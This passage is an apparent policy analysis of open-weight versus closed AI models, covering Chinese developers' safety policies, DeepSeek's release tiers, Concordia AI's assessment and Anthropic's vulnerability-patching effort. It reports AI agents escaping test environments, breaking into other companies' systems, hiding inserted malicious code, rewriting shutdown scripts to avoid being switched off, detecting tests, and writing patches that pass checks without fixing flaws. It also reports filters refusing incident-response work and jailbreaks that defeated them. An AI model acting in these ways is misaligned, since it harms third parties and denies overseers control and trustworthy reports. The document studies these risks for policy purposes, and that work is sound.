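Guarding a model also means keeping AI agents from doing harm nobody asked for. Many of the most serious known failures of this kind in 2026 involved closed American models. In July, for example, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports that by mid-August, OpenAI, Anthropic and independent security researchers had all revealed cases of agents escaping from test environments.

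MacCarthy describes two more. In one, which UK AISI reported, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, then tried to hide what it had done when people discovered it. In the other, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet during a cybersecurity test because Irregular, the firm that later tested GLM-5.3, had set up the test wrongly. The model then altered another company's internal systems. Meta disclosed this on 5 August, nearly four weeks after releasing the model publicly.

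Chinese models misbehave as well. Security researchers reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 got out of its test environment, though it didn't break into anyone else's systems. AsiaOne says that Reuters found at least 20 studies in which agents running on Chinese models deceived people, concealed failures or tried to get around restrictions. Irregular also caught GLM-5.3 getting correct answers by reproducing code from memory, which the testers had told it not to do. But AsiaOne reports no evidence that Chinese agents had escaped their operators' control. That is consistent with the Kimi K3 case only if leaving a test environment doesn't count as escaping the operator's control.

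The record doesn't show that Chinese developers are more careful. The leading American models are better at hacking, so an agent running on one can do more damage if it strays. American companies have also disclosed some of their own failures, while a Chinese company might not have reported a similar accident.

Keeping a model closed does little to prevent such accidents, because the developer or its testers often run the agent themselves. It does make the response easier, because a developer that discovers a dangerous flaw in a closed model can stop serving it everywhere, while each person running an open-weight model has to notice the problem and act.

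### How much of the gap follows the border?

The answer depends on who is trying to misuse the model. Suppose one developer is careful and another careless, and each could release its model with open or closed weights. The table gives invented figures for the share of dangerous requests their safeguards would block.

| Who is asking | Developer | Closed | Open-weight |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Casual user | Careful | 95% | 70% |
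| Casual user | Careless | 60% | 40% |
| Skilled attacker | Careful | 90% | 0% |
| Skilled attacker | Careless | 40% | 0% |

Existing tests mostly compare a careful developer's closed model with a less careful developer's open one. For the casual user, the gap between them is 55 points (95 − 40). If the careful developer released its weights, the gap would shrink by 25 points, and the remaining 30 would be due to the difference in care. For the skilled attacker, the gap is 90 points, and releasing the weights would eliminate it.

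Closing the careless developer's model would recover only 40 of those 90 points. A closed service makes lasting safeguards possible, but the developer still has to build good ones. A company such as xAI can therefore keep a model closed and still guard it badly. For the same reason, persuading Chinese developers to stop releasing weights would not by itself bring their safeguards up to the level of the best American ones.

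For skilled misuse, then, nearly all of the gap between the best-guarded American models and the Chinese open-weight ones comes from the decision to release the weights. For casual misuse, some of the gap probably reflects how much care developers take. The Future of Life Institute's grades suggest that care differs on average between the two countries, but differs more between companies within the United States. Nobody has published a comparison that reliably measures either share.

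A developer's country still helps predict whether its models will be open. AsiaOne notes that Chinese developers have embraced open weights while OpenAI and Anthropic have largely kept their strongest models closed, and The Next Web reports that China's president, Xi Jinping, has backed open release. So the most capable models without lasting safeguards are Chinese for now, as GLM-5.3 was when it came out. But open release isn't limited to Chinese developers. Meta plans to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, a newer version of the model that altered another company's systems. Once it does, a skilled attacker will be able to strip the safeguards from an American model as easily as from a Chinese one.

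## What do safeguards on closed models achieve once open models catch up?

The displacement argument is that once an open-weight model is good enough for an attack, a closed model's refusal prevents little, because an attacker who can strip the open model's safeguards will use it instead. If this is right, the third premise holds for misuse, and overall safety depends on the least guarded capable model.

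How much a refusal prevents depends on how many people switch successfully. Suppose 100 people ask a closed model for help with an attack, and its safeguards stop 90 of them. If no open model can help, all 90 attacks fail. If an open model can help, and 80% of the 90 succeed with it, the safeguards have prevented only 18 attacks. In general:

attacks prevented = attacks refused × (1 − s)

Here s is the share of refused attackers who succeed elsewhere. Better safeguards on the closed model increase the number of refusals but do not change s. If s is 0.8, even perfect safeguards prevent only 20 of 100 attacks.

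Switching from a closed model to an open one is cheap. UK AISI estimated that one attempt at its simulated network attack costs about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused one of the institute's shorter hacking tasks, but the testers got past this by retrying a few times. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, hosts thousands of copies of open models without guardrails.

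Skill is probably a bigger obstacle. In *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, Hall cites Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student in computer science at Cambridge, who thinks much of the danger lies in the "harness", the software around a model that lets it run code and act by itself. An attacker who switches to an open model still needs a good harness. So s is probably highest for skilled attackers, who can also do the most damage.

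Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, makes a broader version of the argument. He told Hall that once capable models are freely available, restricting American developers is unlikely to stop malicious people elsewhere from getting comparable capabilities. He also questioned leaving the most powerful systems in the hands of a few companies. But even if restrictions can't prevent a capability from spreading, they may usefully delay it.

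Similar reasoning can justify releasing an open model if its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what existing models already make possible, is small. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned it to perform malicious tasks and concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. Özcan and colleagues object that each release raises the baseline for the next, so several releases could each add little risk but together add a lot.

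The displacement argument doesn't justify dropping the safeguards on closed models, which still protect the band of capabilities that open models lack.

### The preparation window

A delay is useful if defenders do something with it. In cybersecurity, the preparation window is supposed to work like this:

1. A developer finds a dangerous new hacking ability in a closed model and withholds the model from the public.
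2. It gives early access to people who maintain important software.
3. They use the model to search their own code for flaws.
4. People check which findings are real, and programmers write patches.
5. Users install the patches.
6. An open-weight model with similar ability comes out, and attackers who use it find fewer flaws left to exploit.

Anthropic tried this with Mythos Preview. On 7 April, its *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, would use the model to secure their systems. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and offered up to $100 million of free use. It expected other developers to have similar capabilities before long, including some who might not deploy them safely.

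Mythos Preview's early finds included a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. The maintainers fixed both flaws before Anthropic described them publicly. Attackers who find the same flaws with an open model can't use them against computers that have the patches installed.

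Some partners also moved quickly. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a May update on the project's first weeks, reported that Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. The latest release from the security company Palo Alto Networks included more than five times as many patches as usual.

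### How much have defenders fixed?

Defenders as a whole have found far more flaws than they have fixed. The best public evidence concerns open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws that its models find there. In a November review of the ledger, Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. That gives a fixed share of:

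217 / (217 + 4,866) ≈ 4%

Anthropic (2026) reports a higher figure on its dashboard for the same date, 2 November, with patches for 629 of 5,087 reported flaws, or 12%. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, attributes the difference to Anthropic counting every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, even if they never replied to its report. Only 217 of the 629 are marked "fixed" in the ledger. The 12% is therefore the better estimate of the share of reported flaws that maintainers have repaired.

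Even 12% may make the project look worse than it is. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) shows the ledger growing from 2,736 entries on 8 September to 7,349 on 2 November, so many reports were probably recent. By convention, maintainers get 90 days before the finder publishes a flaw. Some reports are also wrong. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 to maintainers without a check by an outside security firm. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, confirmed six as minor and had nine still to assess. The count also leaves out flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products.

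Other figures are less encouraging. Anthropic's models had found 37,966 possible flaws by November, but outside firms had reviewed only 6,376 of them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says the bottleneck is how many findings the company's staff can check. VulnCheck also found that the ledger had gained only 15 fixes in the two months to November. Even a released patch protects only those who install it.

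VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, and Garrity is a harsh critic of the project. Garrity seems to misread the ledger's many duplicates as a sign that other people find and fix the flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that Anthropic has already listed under another entry, so the duplicates don't show how fast anyone else is finding the same flaws.

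### How long would the window have to be?

If open models lag by four to seven months, there is enough time to fix a single flaw before they catch up. In May, Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks, and by convention users then have about 45 days to install the patch before the finder publishes the details. Together, these periods add up to about two months.

The difficulty is the number of flaws. Let N be the number that defenders need to fix, f the number they fix each month, and d the months that users need to install the last patches. The window then has to last about:

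W = N / f + d

By Anthropic's count, maintainers patched 629 flaws in about seven months, or roughly 90 a month. The table also shows a hypothetical pace of 1,000 a month, and it sets d at 1.5 months.

| What defenders need to fix | Flaws | Window needed at 90 fixes a month | Window needed at 1,000 a month |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Serious flaws that Anthropic had reported by May | 530 | 7.4 months | 2.0 months |
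| All flaws that Anthropic had reported by November | 5,087 | 58 months | 6.6 months |

At the actual pace, fixing the serious flaws would take slightly longer than the window of four to seven months, and fixing all the flaws would take nearly five years. These estimates are rough because the formula treats the reports as a single queue, when they concern 680 projects working in parallel. A well-staffed project with three reports may finish in weeks, while a volunteer with fifty may never finish. The continuing search will also produce more findings.

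Large companies can patch flaws much faster. Anthropic says its business customers patched more than 2,100 in three weeks with another model, Opus 4.7, largely because they were fixing their own code and didn't have to wait for volunteers. AI could speed up open-source work too, but its patches need checking. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 write patches for six serious and complicated flaws (*Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*). The models seldom closed every known route of attack without also breaking something. They often fixed only some of the vulnerable code, or added checks that let it pass the tests without removing the cause. Newer models may do better, and simpler flaws are presumably easier to fix.

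Defenders may already have lost the head start that Mythos Preview gave them against some attacks. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and in Anthropic's tests GLM-5.3 built working attacks nearly as often as Mythos Preview did. On 8 September, shortly after the weights came out, Anthropic's ledger listed only 202 flaws as fixed. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a broader measure, and its results are more reassuring. It finds that GLM-5.3 matches the closed models of six to seven months earlier, which would put it behind Mythos Preview.

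Safeguards on a closed model can also fail before open models catch up. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* that in June the Trump administration blocked the distribution of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after hearing of a jailbreak that got past Fable's limits on hacking. If attackers had found such a jailbreak in a model on general release, they wouldn't have needed to wait for a comparable open model.

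An open developer can instead lengthen the window by weakening a model's dangerous skills before release. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it planned to publish. Attackers can remove a model's refusals in minutes, but they would have to train a missing skill back in. It is unclear how well this works. Özcan and colleagues note that researchers have criticised methods for erasing risky knowledge because the methods damage useful abilities or because attackers can get around them.

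Defenders also have to start again each time the leading models improve. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger security than the institute's earlier tests and no deliberately planted way in. With their safeguards off, the two OpenAI models broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Patching every flaw Mythos Preview could find might not stop models like these. Safeguards on closed models therefore give defenders a series of short periods that seem long enough for well-funded companies to fix their worst flaws, but too short for much of the open-source software they depend on to be fixed.

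### When safeguards stop the defenders

Safeguards can also hinder the people they are meant to protect. After OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July, Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 of their actions to analyse. It first tried leading American models through their developers' services. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says this required submitting large numbers of real attack commands, which the safety filters blocked because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

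Hugging Face then ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own computers and used it to work out the order of events, which passwords and access keys the intruder had touched, and which actions were decoys. This took hours, while such work usually takes days. Because the model ran locally, the company did not have to send the log, with the stolen credentials in it, to an outside service.

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, concluded that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. This is the displacement argument, that attackers will go elsewhere, with the added point that honest users are left with the refusals. Clem Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, told Forlini that tools which refuse to examine malicious code are dangerous in the middle of an attack. In its own account, the company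 was more cautious, saying that the case was no argument against safety measures on closed models and advising defenders to have a capable model ready on their own computers before an attack.

The incident is good evidence that filters can block urgent defensive work. But it doesn't show that refused attackers switch to open models, because the attackers were OpenAI's own agents. Hugging Face didn't need the most capable model to analyse the log. GLM-5.2 was good enough, so defenders could have benefited from open models even if the most dangerous hacking abilities had stayed closed.

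Developers can reduce this burden by restricting known defenders less. Anthropic had begun doing this by May, and in October it expanded the programme to three levels of access. But defenders have to apply before they need access, since an attack may be over in a weekend. Such programmes also leave some researchers out. Foerster says that academics who study attacks have a much harder time getting special access than those who study defence.

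### Why biology may gain less

Defenders who get early access to a model that can explain how to make a dangerous virus can't protect people with anything like a software patch. They need a vaccine or drug, which they have to develop, test, manufacture and distribute. Even the first Covid-19 vaccines, which were developed exceptionally fast, took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to authorisation. A window of four to seven months would have closed before then, and their developers knew which virus to target.

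Some defences work against many pathogens. Özcan and colleagues recommend stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA, so that suppliers can catch a customer who is trying to assemble something dangerous. Better protective equipment and earlier detection of outbreaks would also help. Governments can begin all of this without access to an advanced model, so the window before open models catch up only gives them more time, which they may not use. In cybersecurity, defenders can also use the window to learn what to fix.

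Also, no one knows how long it will take after closed models can give serious help with a biological weapon for open models to do the same. The published lags come from tests of hacking or general ability, and Chinese developers could be much further behind in biology, or hardly behind at all. If an open model can already give this help, safeguards on closed models no longer keep it out of reach.

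### Are open models already dangerous?

Open models are capable enough at hacking to cause harm, but there is still little evidence that they have caused serious harm. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical flaws that came to light in late October, including one in the programming platform GitLab. Some people called it "Black October" and saw it as the point where the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. Lambert interprets the strain on security teams as a sign that the system is working, since more people are now trying to fix the internet's software. Finding a flaw also doesn't mean that anyone has used it in an attack, and attackers are known to have exploited two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic.

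The best direct evidence in biology is a randomised trial of 153 novices in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) found that help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether novices completed a core set of tasks. A laboratory trial is more informative than a written test because a person can know every step of a procedure and still fail to carry it out. The result suggests that knowledge was not the main obstacle for beginners.

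The trial doesn't rule out a smaller effect, which a study of this size could miss. It also doesn't show what AI can do for people with laboratory training, who need less help with the practical work and may be closer to succeeding. The models it tested are also now more than a year old.

Anthropic had been more worried about models of that generation. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The trial doesn't contradict that decision, since Anthropic had not concluded that Opus 4 was dangerous. The trial suggests that the danger from novices is smaller than Anthropic feared it might be, but leaves some of the uncertainty behind that decision.

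Open-weight models have since passed Opus 4 in general capability. CAISI rated GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, which came out about seven months after Opus 4. If general capability were a reliable guide, anyone could now download a model that Anthropic would have released only with stronger safeguards, and could remove any safeguards it had.

But a model can catch up in general capability through better coding and mathematics while remaining worse at explaining how to grow a virus or why an experiment failed. Repeating the laboratory trial using a current open-weight model with its refusals removed, and including some trained biologists among the participants, would be a much better test than any comparison of overall scores.

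## Do Chinese developers follow safety norms of their own?

Developers that no allied law binds can still set safety limits for themselves, though they may guard their models less well than allied developers do. On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek, which normally publishes the weights of its models, used a 12-page summary of its internal policy on "systemic risk" to set out conditions under which it would withhold them. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) describes the summary in detail. A week before the summary came out, Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, published an assessment of DeepSeek's flagship model, paid for by DeepSeek.

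### DeepSeek's conditions for releasing weights

DeepSeek's policy covers large-scale cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Manipulation means using persuasion or deception to sway large numbers of people, or a few whose decisions matter greatly. *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, 2026) reports that DeepSeek defines loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably steer, modify or shut down a model. The definition includes models that copy or improve themselves, deceive people or seek power. President Trump's executive order concerns only hacking. DeepSeek's list is closer to the European Commission's list of systemic risks, though it omits nuclear and radiological weapons.

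Before a release, DeepSeek tests what the model can do in each area, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Testing for tendencies is useful because a model that can deceive people may not tend to do so, as 刘 (2026) explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*.

DeepSeek assesses its hosted service and its downloadable weights separately. Approval for the service does not cover the weights (ChinaTechNews, *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI*, 2026). If DeepSeek plans to publish a model's weights, it must also test the model without the filters that protect its hosted service.

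DeepSeek then compares the model with the strongest open-weight model available and with the leading closed models, and places it in one of three tiers:

| Tier | The model's capability in a risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The usual safety assessment |
| L2 | Level with or above that model, but below the leading closed models | A red-line analysis, strict safeguards and approval by DeepSeek's ethics committee |
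| L3 | Level with or above the leading closed models | As for L2, and the analysis must show a documented safety margin |

The red-line analysis estimates how close the model comes to a red line, a level of risk that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. For L2 models, DeepSeek promises to prefer safeguards that still work after release and to consider releasing the models in stages.

TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that DeepSeek classifies each risk area separately instead of using an overall ranking. As an example with invented scores, suppose the strongest open-weight model scores 60 in both hacking and biology, and the leading closed models score 80 in both. A new DeepSeek model that scores 85 in hacking and 50 in biology would be L3 for hacking and L1 for biology. The hacking result alone would presumably be enough for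 DeepSeek to withhold the weights. A high mathematics score would not affect the tier.

If the remaining risk is too high, DeepSeek can postpone the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability, as 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) reports. The ethics committee has at least seven members from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and it can invite outside experts. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) describes the committee as newly established.

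### How much would the policy hold back?

The L3 rule is the one that made headlines, but DeepSeek may seldom have to use it. A model can reach L3 only if it catches up with the leaders in one of the four areas. US government testers put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models, and it trailed them by a wide margin in hacking. The rule might apply a little earlier than this gap suggests, because DeepSeek compares its models with closed models that customers can pay to access. If that excludes models that American companies have withheld, L3 begins somewhat below the true frontier.

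L2 matters more for misuse. An attacker who can strip a model's safeguards gains little from an L1 model, because a better open-weight model already exists. An L2 release gives that attacker something new and shrinks the range of capabilities that only closed models have. The policy allows such releases, subject to a red-line analysis by DeepSeek and approval by a committee made up mostly of DeepSeek staff.

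DeepSeek's current flagship would probably not have reached even L2. Concordia AI found that the model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the strongest open-weight models in every area Concordia tested. Under the new policy, DeepSeek could therefore have published the weights after its usual assessment. Several such releases could still add up to a large risk. DeepSeek's policy accounts for this on paper by requiring risk estimates to record a release's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal one.

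The policy has no fixed numerical limits. Its tiers depend on what other companies' models can do, so they move whenever a rival releases a better one. The L3 rule requires a sufficient safety margin without specifying its size, and 程 lists measuring this margin among the problems still unsolved across the industry. American companies' policies also rely heavily on judgement, but a threshold such as OpenAI's for biology refers to harm in the world, so it doesn't move when a rival releases a stronger model.

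No outside body enforces the policy either. DeepSeek does the analysis, records the safety margin and decides whether it is wide enough. Liu doubts whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests. The same doubt applies to most American safety policies, although California now requires the largest developers to publish their frameworks and comply with them.

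DeepSeek has published only a summary of its policy, and outsiders may not be able to rely even on that. On 4 December, *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), from the Chinese news site 观察者网, reported that the summary had disappeared from DeepSeek's website, and relied on copies that readers had saved. It gave no reason for the removal. DeepSeek may have withdrawn the policy, or may only be correcting the summary.

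One of the safeguards for open weights also looks weak. DeepSeek promises that its licences and terms of use will cover the dangers the policy names, but it has released most of its weights under the permissive MIT licence. DeepSeek would have to change that licence to keep its promise for downloaded models, and a criminal would ignore the new licence anyway. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data could do more, because it is harder to undo. DeepSeek says it checks and filters its training data, but its summary describes this only in general terms.

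### Concordia AI's assessment

*DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), by the consultancy Concordia AI, tested the August version of V4 Pro for hacking, biological and chemical risks, manipulation and loss of control. It compared the model with the April version, two other Chinese models (GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. DeepSeek commissioned the work, but Concordia AI designed and ran the tests. The two agreed the fee in advance, and DeepSeek had no right to change or block the findings.

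Concordia AI used standard benchmarks and had testers attack the model's safeguards. It ran tests with and without additional filters around the model. It checked whether the model might have seen the test questions in training, and read the logs for signs that the model had recognised a test, refused a task it could have done, or found a shortcut.

The best-known result concerns shutdown scripts, which are short programs that switch a model off. Without guardrails, V4 Pro rewrote the script to avoid being shut down in 40% of the relevant cases. With guardrails, it did so in 12%. The guardrails therefore prevented about 70% of these attempts:

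(40 − 12) / 40 = 70%

Anyone who runs the downloaded model without adding filters should expect something closer to the 40% figure. That includes an ordinary company that uses the model to run an agent on its own computers, so loss of control could occur without an attacker.

Neither figure is a good estimate of how often the model would resist shutdown in real use. Concordia AI found that V4 Pro often appeared to detect that it was being tested, especially in the shutdown tests. A model that detects a test might behave better than usual, or it might treat the scenario as a game and behave worse. Rewriting a script is also much easier than escaping human control, and the model showed only limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act secretly over long periods.

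The result is not a complete surprise, though. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reported in October that a Chinese AI safety group had already found that DeepSeek's latest model could disable shutdown software, take advantage of weak monitoring and, in long tasks, obey deceptive instructions.

Concordia AI found that V4 Pro could help people find and exploit security flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. On some biology tests, the model did better than human experts or other human baselines, and it might help people solve laboratory problems or interpret DNA and protein sequences. This is some evidence that open-weight models have useful biological knowledge, but it comes from written tests, not laboratory work.

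The August version was much safer than the April version, but its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 when testers adapted their jailbreaks to the model's responses. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18 to 47 points, with the largest gain in biology. With the guardrails, V4 Pro was at least as safe as the comparable open-weight models.

Concordia AI ran its tests through DeepSeek's paid API, so it saw only the model's answers and did not alter the weights. The unguarded tests are much closer to the conditions of an open release than tests of the hosted service are, but in the worst case an attacker would also remove the model's refusals.

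The terms of the assessment compare well with common industry practice. OpenAI, for example, can redact confidential information from its outside assessors' reports and ask them to delay publication. Concordia AI is not fully independent, since its business is advising AI companies and it helped write the framework that DeepSeek uses for its red lines. But it published results that were embarrassing for its client. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*, adds that the American research group FAR.AI had earlier called V4 Pro's safeguards brittle in high-risk areas, which is consistent with Concordia AI's findings.

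### Frameworks, commitments and an association

DeepSeek takes its red lines from the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0*, by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed research institute. The two organisations published the first version in July 2025. The framework sorts models into three zones. Developers can release green-zone models with ordinary precautions, need stronger safeguards for yellow-zone models, and should suspend development or deployment of red-zone models.

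The framework DeepSeek uses defines each risk by where people will run the model, who might cause harm with it, and which of its abilities would make the harm possible. A model that can find flaws in a power grid's software may pose an acceptable risk if the developer offers it only to the grid's engineers, on a closely monitored service. Once the weights are public, criminals can run the model without any monitoring, so the same ability could cross a red line. It therefore makes sense for DeepSeek to require separate approval for releasing weights.

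In December 2024, before this framework existed, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai), signed AI safety commitments drawn up by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a Chinese trade body. They promised to set up safety teams, have testers attack their models before release, and be more open about their models' abilities and limits. These commitments overlap with the Seoul commitments, but they don't require companies to define an intolerable level of risk or hold back a model that reaches it. DeepSeek's new policy partly fills that gap.

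China also has a rough counterpart to the allied safety institutes. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, brings together universities, laboratories and state-linked research bodies. It has mainly represented China in international discussions of AI safety, and it has no power to block the release of a model. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, traces the association to a small group of Chinese scientists who began to worry about AI in the late 2010s. International events such as the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain helped make AI safety a legitimate policy concern in China, but economic growth remained a higher priority.

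Chinese safety norms did not develop separately from Western ones, which matters for the weakest-link argument. DeepSeek uses the European term "systemic risk", and the EU's AI Office chose Concordia AI as one of 20 organisations for a workshop on the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators. DeepSeek may partly be preparing for European law, but the Chinese framework covers much the same dangers and could explain the resemblance by itself.

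### What Chinese law requires

China regulates AI services heavily, but mostly to control the content they produce. Its main rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values". Services that could shape public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. Some of the work of complying also helps prevent catastrophes, because a company that must filter political content builds teams and software that can filter questions about weapons too.

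China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply only to services for the public in mainland China. They don't cover a company's internal research or the use of downloaded weights in other countries. A developer could comply fully and still publish a model that people abroad can use without filters.

Other Chinese documents deal with catastrophic risk more directly. In September 2025, the national committee for cybersecurity standards published the second version of its *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which warns that people could lose control of AI and that models could spread the knowledge needed for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The framework is guidance and carries no penalties. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to monitoring and assessing AI risks, but the provision is general and sets no test that a model must pass.

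Rules on research ethics are more specific. Since December 2023, companies that do ethically sensitive AI research have had to set up an ethics committee with at least seven members. DeepSeek's committee has the same minimum size, so the company may have created it partly to comply with the law. Some projects also need a second review by outside experts, including work on systems that can mobilise public opinion and on highly autonomous systems that make decisions where people's safety or health is at risk.

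The Chinese government could quickly change whether companies release open-weight models. Meinhardt and colleagues found that its support had contributed substantially to the growth of these models, but saw no guarantee that the support would continue. One of them, Graham Webster of Stanford University, thinks Beijing has not decided how to balance openness and control. If Beijing came to see powerful open models as a threat to its own security, it could forbid companies to publish them, which would bind DeepSeek much more firmly than a policy that DeepSeek can rewrite. It could instead press companies to keep releasing weights, because the models' popularity abroad gives China influence.

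### Convergence or empty promises?

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) saw Chinese companies' promises as converging with Western companies' promises, and Chinese developers as having become more concerned about risk as their models became more capable. The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and politics, instead stresses the gap between what the companies promise and what they do.

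DeepSeek's record supports both views. It signed the December 2024 commitments, which included testing before release. A year later it released V3.2, apparently without safety testing, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*. However, in September 2025 DIGITIMES relayed a report that DeepSeek had quietly completed an evaluation of frontier risks. Nobody outside the company knew what the evaluation covered or when it took place.

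DIGITIMES also reports that a Chinese company might test a model and say nothing because the authorities are wary of AI risks and the company doesn't want to damage confidence in its products. Sarah Sun, who runs the nonprofit AI Governance Exchange in Singapore, contrasts this with companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, whose published risk reports help them raise money. The very low share of Chinese releases with published safety results may therefore understate how much testing the companies do. But a secret test does little to reassure anyone else, and a company can more easily ignore a bad result if nobody outside knows about it.

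Other Chinese developers have also taken precautions in recent months, mainly against hacking:

| Developer | Precaution |
|---|---|
| Z.ai | Gave security partners early access to GLM-5.3 and delayed publishing its weights for two weeks |
| Moonshot | Reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Alibaba | Announced measures to reduce the hacking ability of its advanced models |
| Tencent | Announced similar measures, and had two safety firms test its Hy4 model before release |

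No allied law required these steps. They suggest that Chinese developers respond to some of the same pressures as American ones, such as the fear of being blamed for a serious attack. But the steps are recent and vary by company, and most concern the danger that received the most attention in 2026. So they are weak evidence that these companies would hold back a model that was dangerous in biology, especially if it was their best product.

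The evidence therefore supports the Carnegie Endowment's view better on what Chinese companies say and the methods they use than on what they have given up. DeepSeek has adopted much of the structure of a Western safety policy, including named risks, tiers and a condition for withholding a model, but it has not yet had to withhold one under that policy. Neither have many companies with safety policies in allied countries, though Anthropic has withheld Mythos Preview from the public and OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after it fell short in safety tests.

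DeepSeek's next release should provide better evidence. The company has promised to publish a model card, which describes the model, with every general-purpose model it releases. Each card is supposed to confirm that DeepSeek assessed the model under the policy, name the risks covered, summarise the results (including those of outside testers) and give the reasons for the release. DeepSeek would break this rule the first time it applied if it published the weights without such a card. A complete card would let outsiders check DeepSeek's reasoning against their own tests of the weights.

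## Do rules for allied developers alone weaken under competition?

So far, competition has weakened American developers' written commitments more than their conduct. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all have safety policies that allow some precautions to depend on what rivals do. Yet in the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each held back a model when no law required it.

Outside developers can put pressure on allied standards by taking customers from companies that follow the standards, or by giving those companies a reason to loosen them.

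### Customers who switch

Programmers have moved to Chinese models quickly. OpenRouter, a service that passes programmers' requests to many companies' models and ranks the models by use, published a study of its traffic in December 2025 with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Chinese open models had grown from about 1% of weekly use in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025. According to a Yicai headline on 30 November 2026, Chinese models had led foreign ones for 31 weeks and had nine times their weekly use. Chinese press counts of this kind usually rely on OpenRouter.

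OpenRouter's customers are unusually free to switch, since they can change models by editing a line of code. Large companies often buy directly from a developer or a cloud provider, and their use doesn't appear in the ranking. The ranking also measures the amount of text processed rather than revenue. If Chinese models process nine times as much text as their foreign rivals at a tenth of the price, they bring in 10% less revenue.

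Download counts support the same conclusion. Meinhardt and colleagues report that in September 2025 Alibaba's Qwen overtook Meta's Llama as the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face. But downloads are an unreliable measure of use, because one company's automated systems may download the same file thousands of times while another company downloads it once and serves millions of people.

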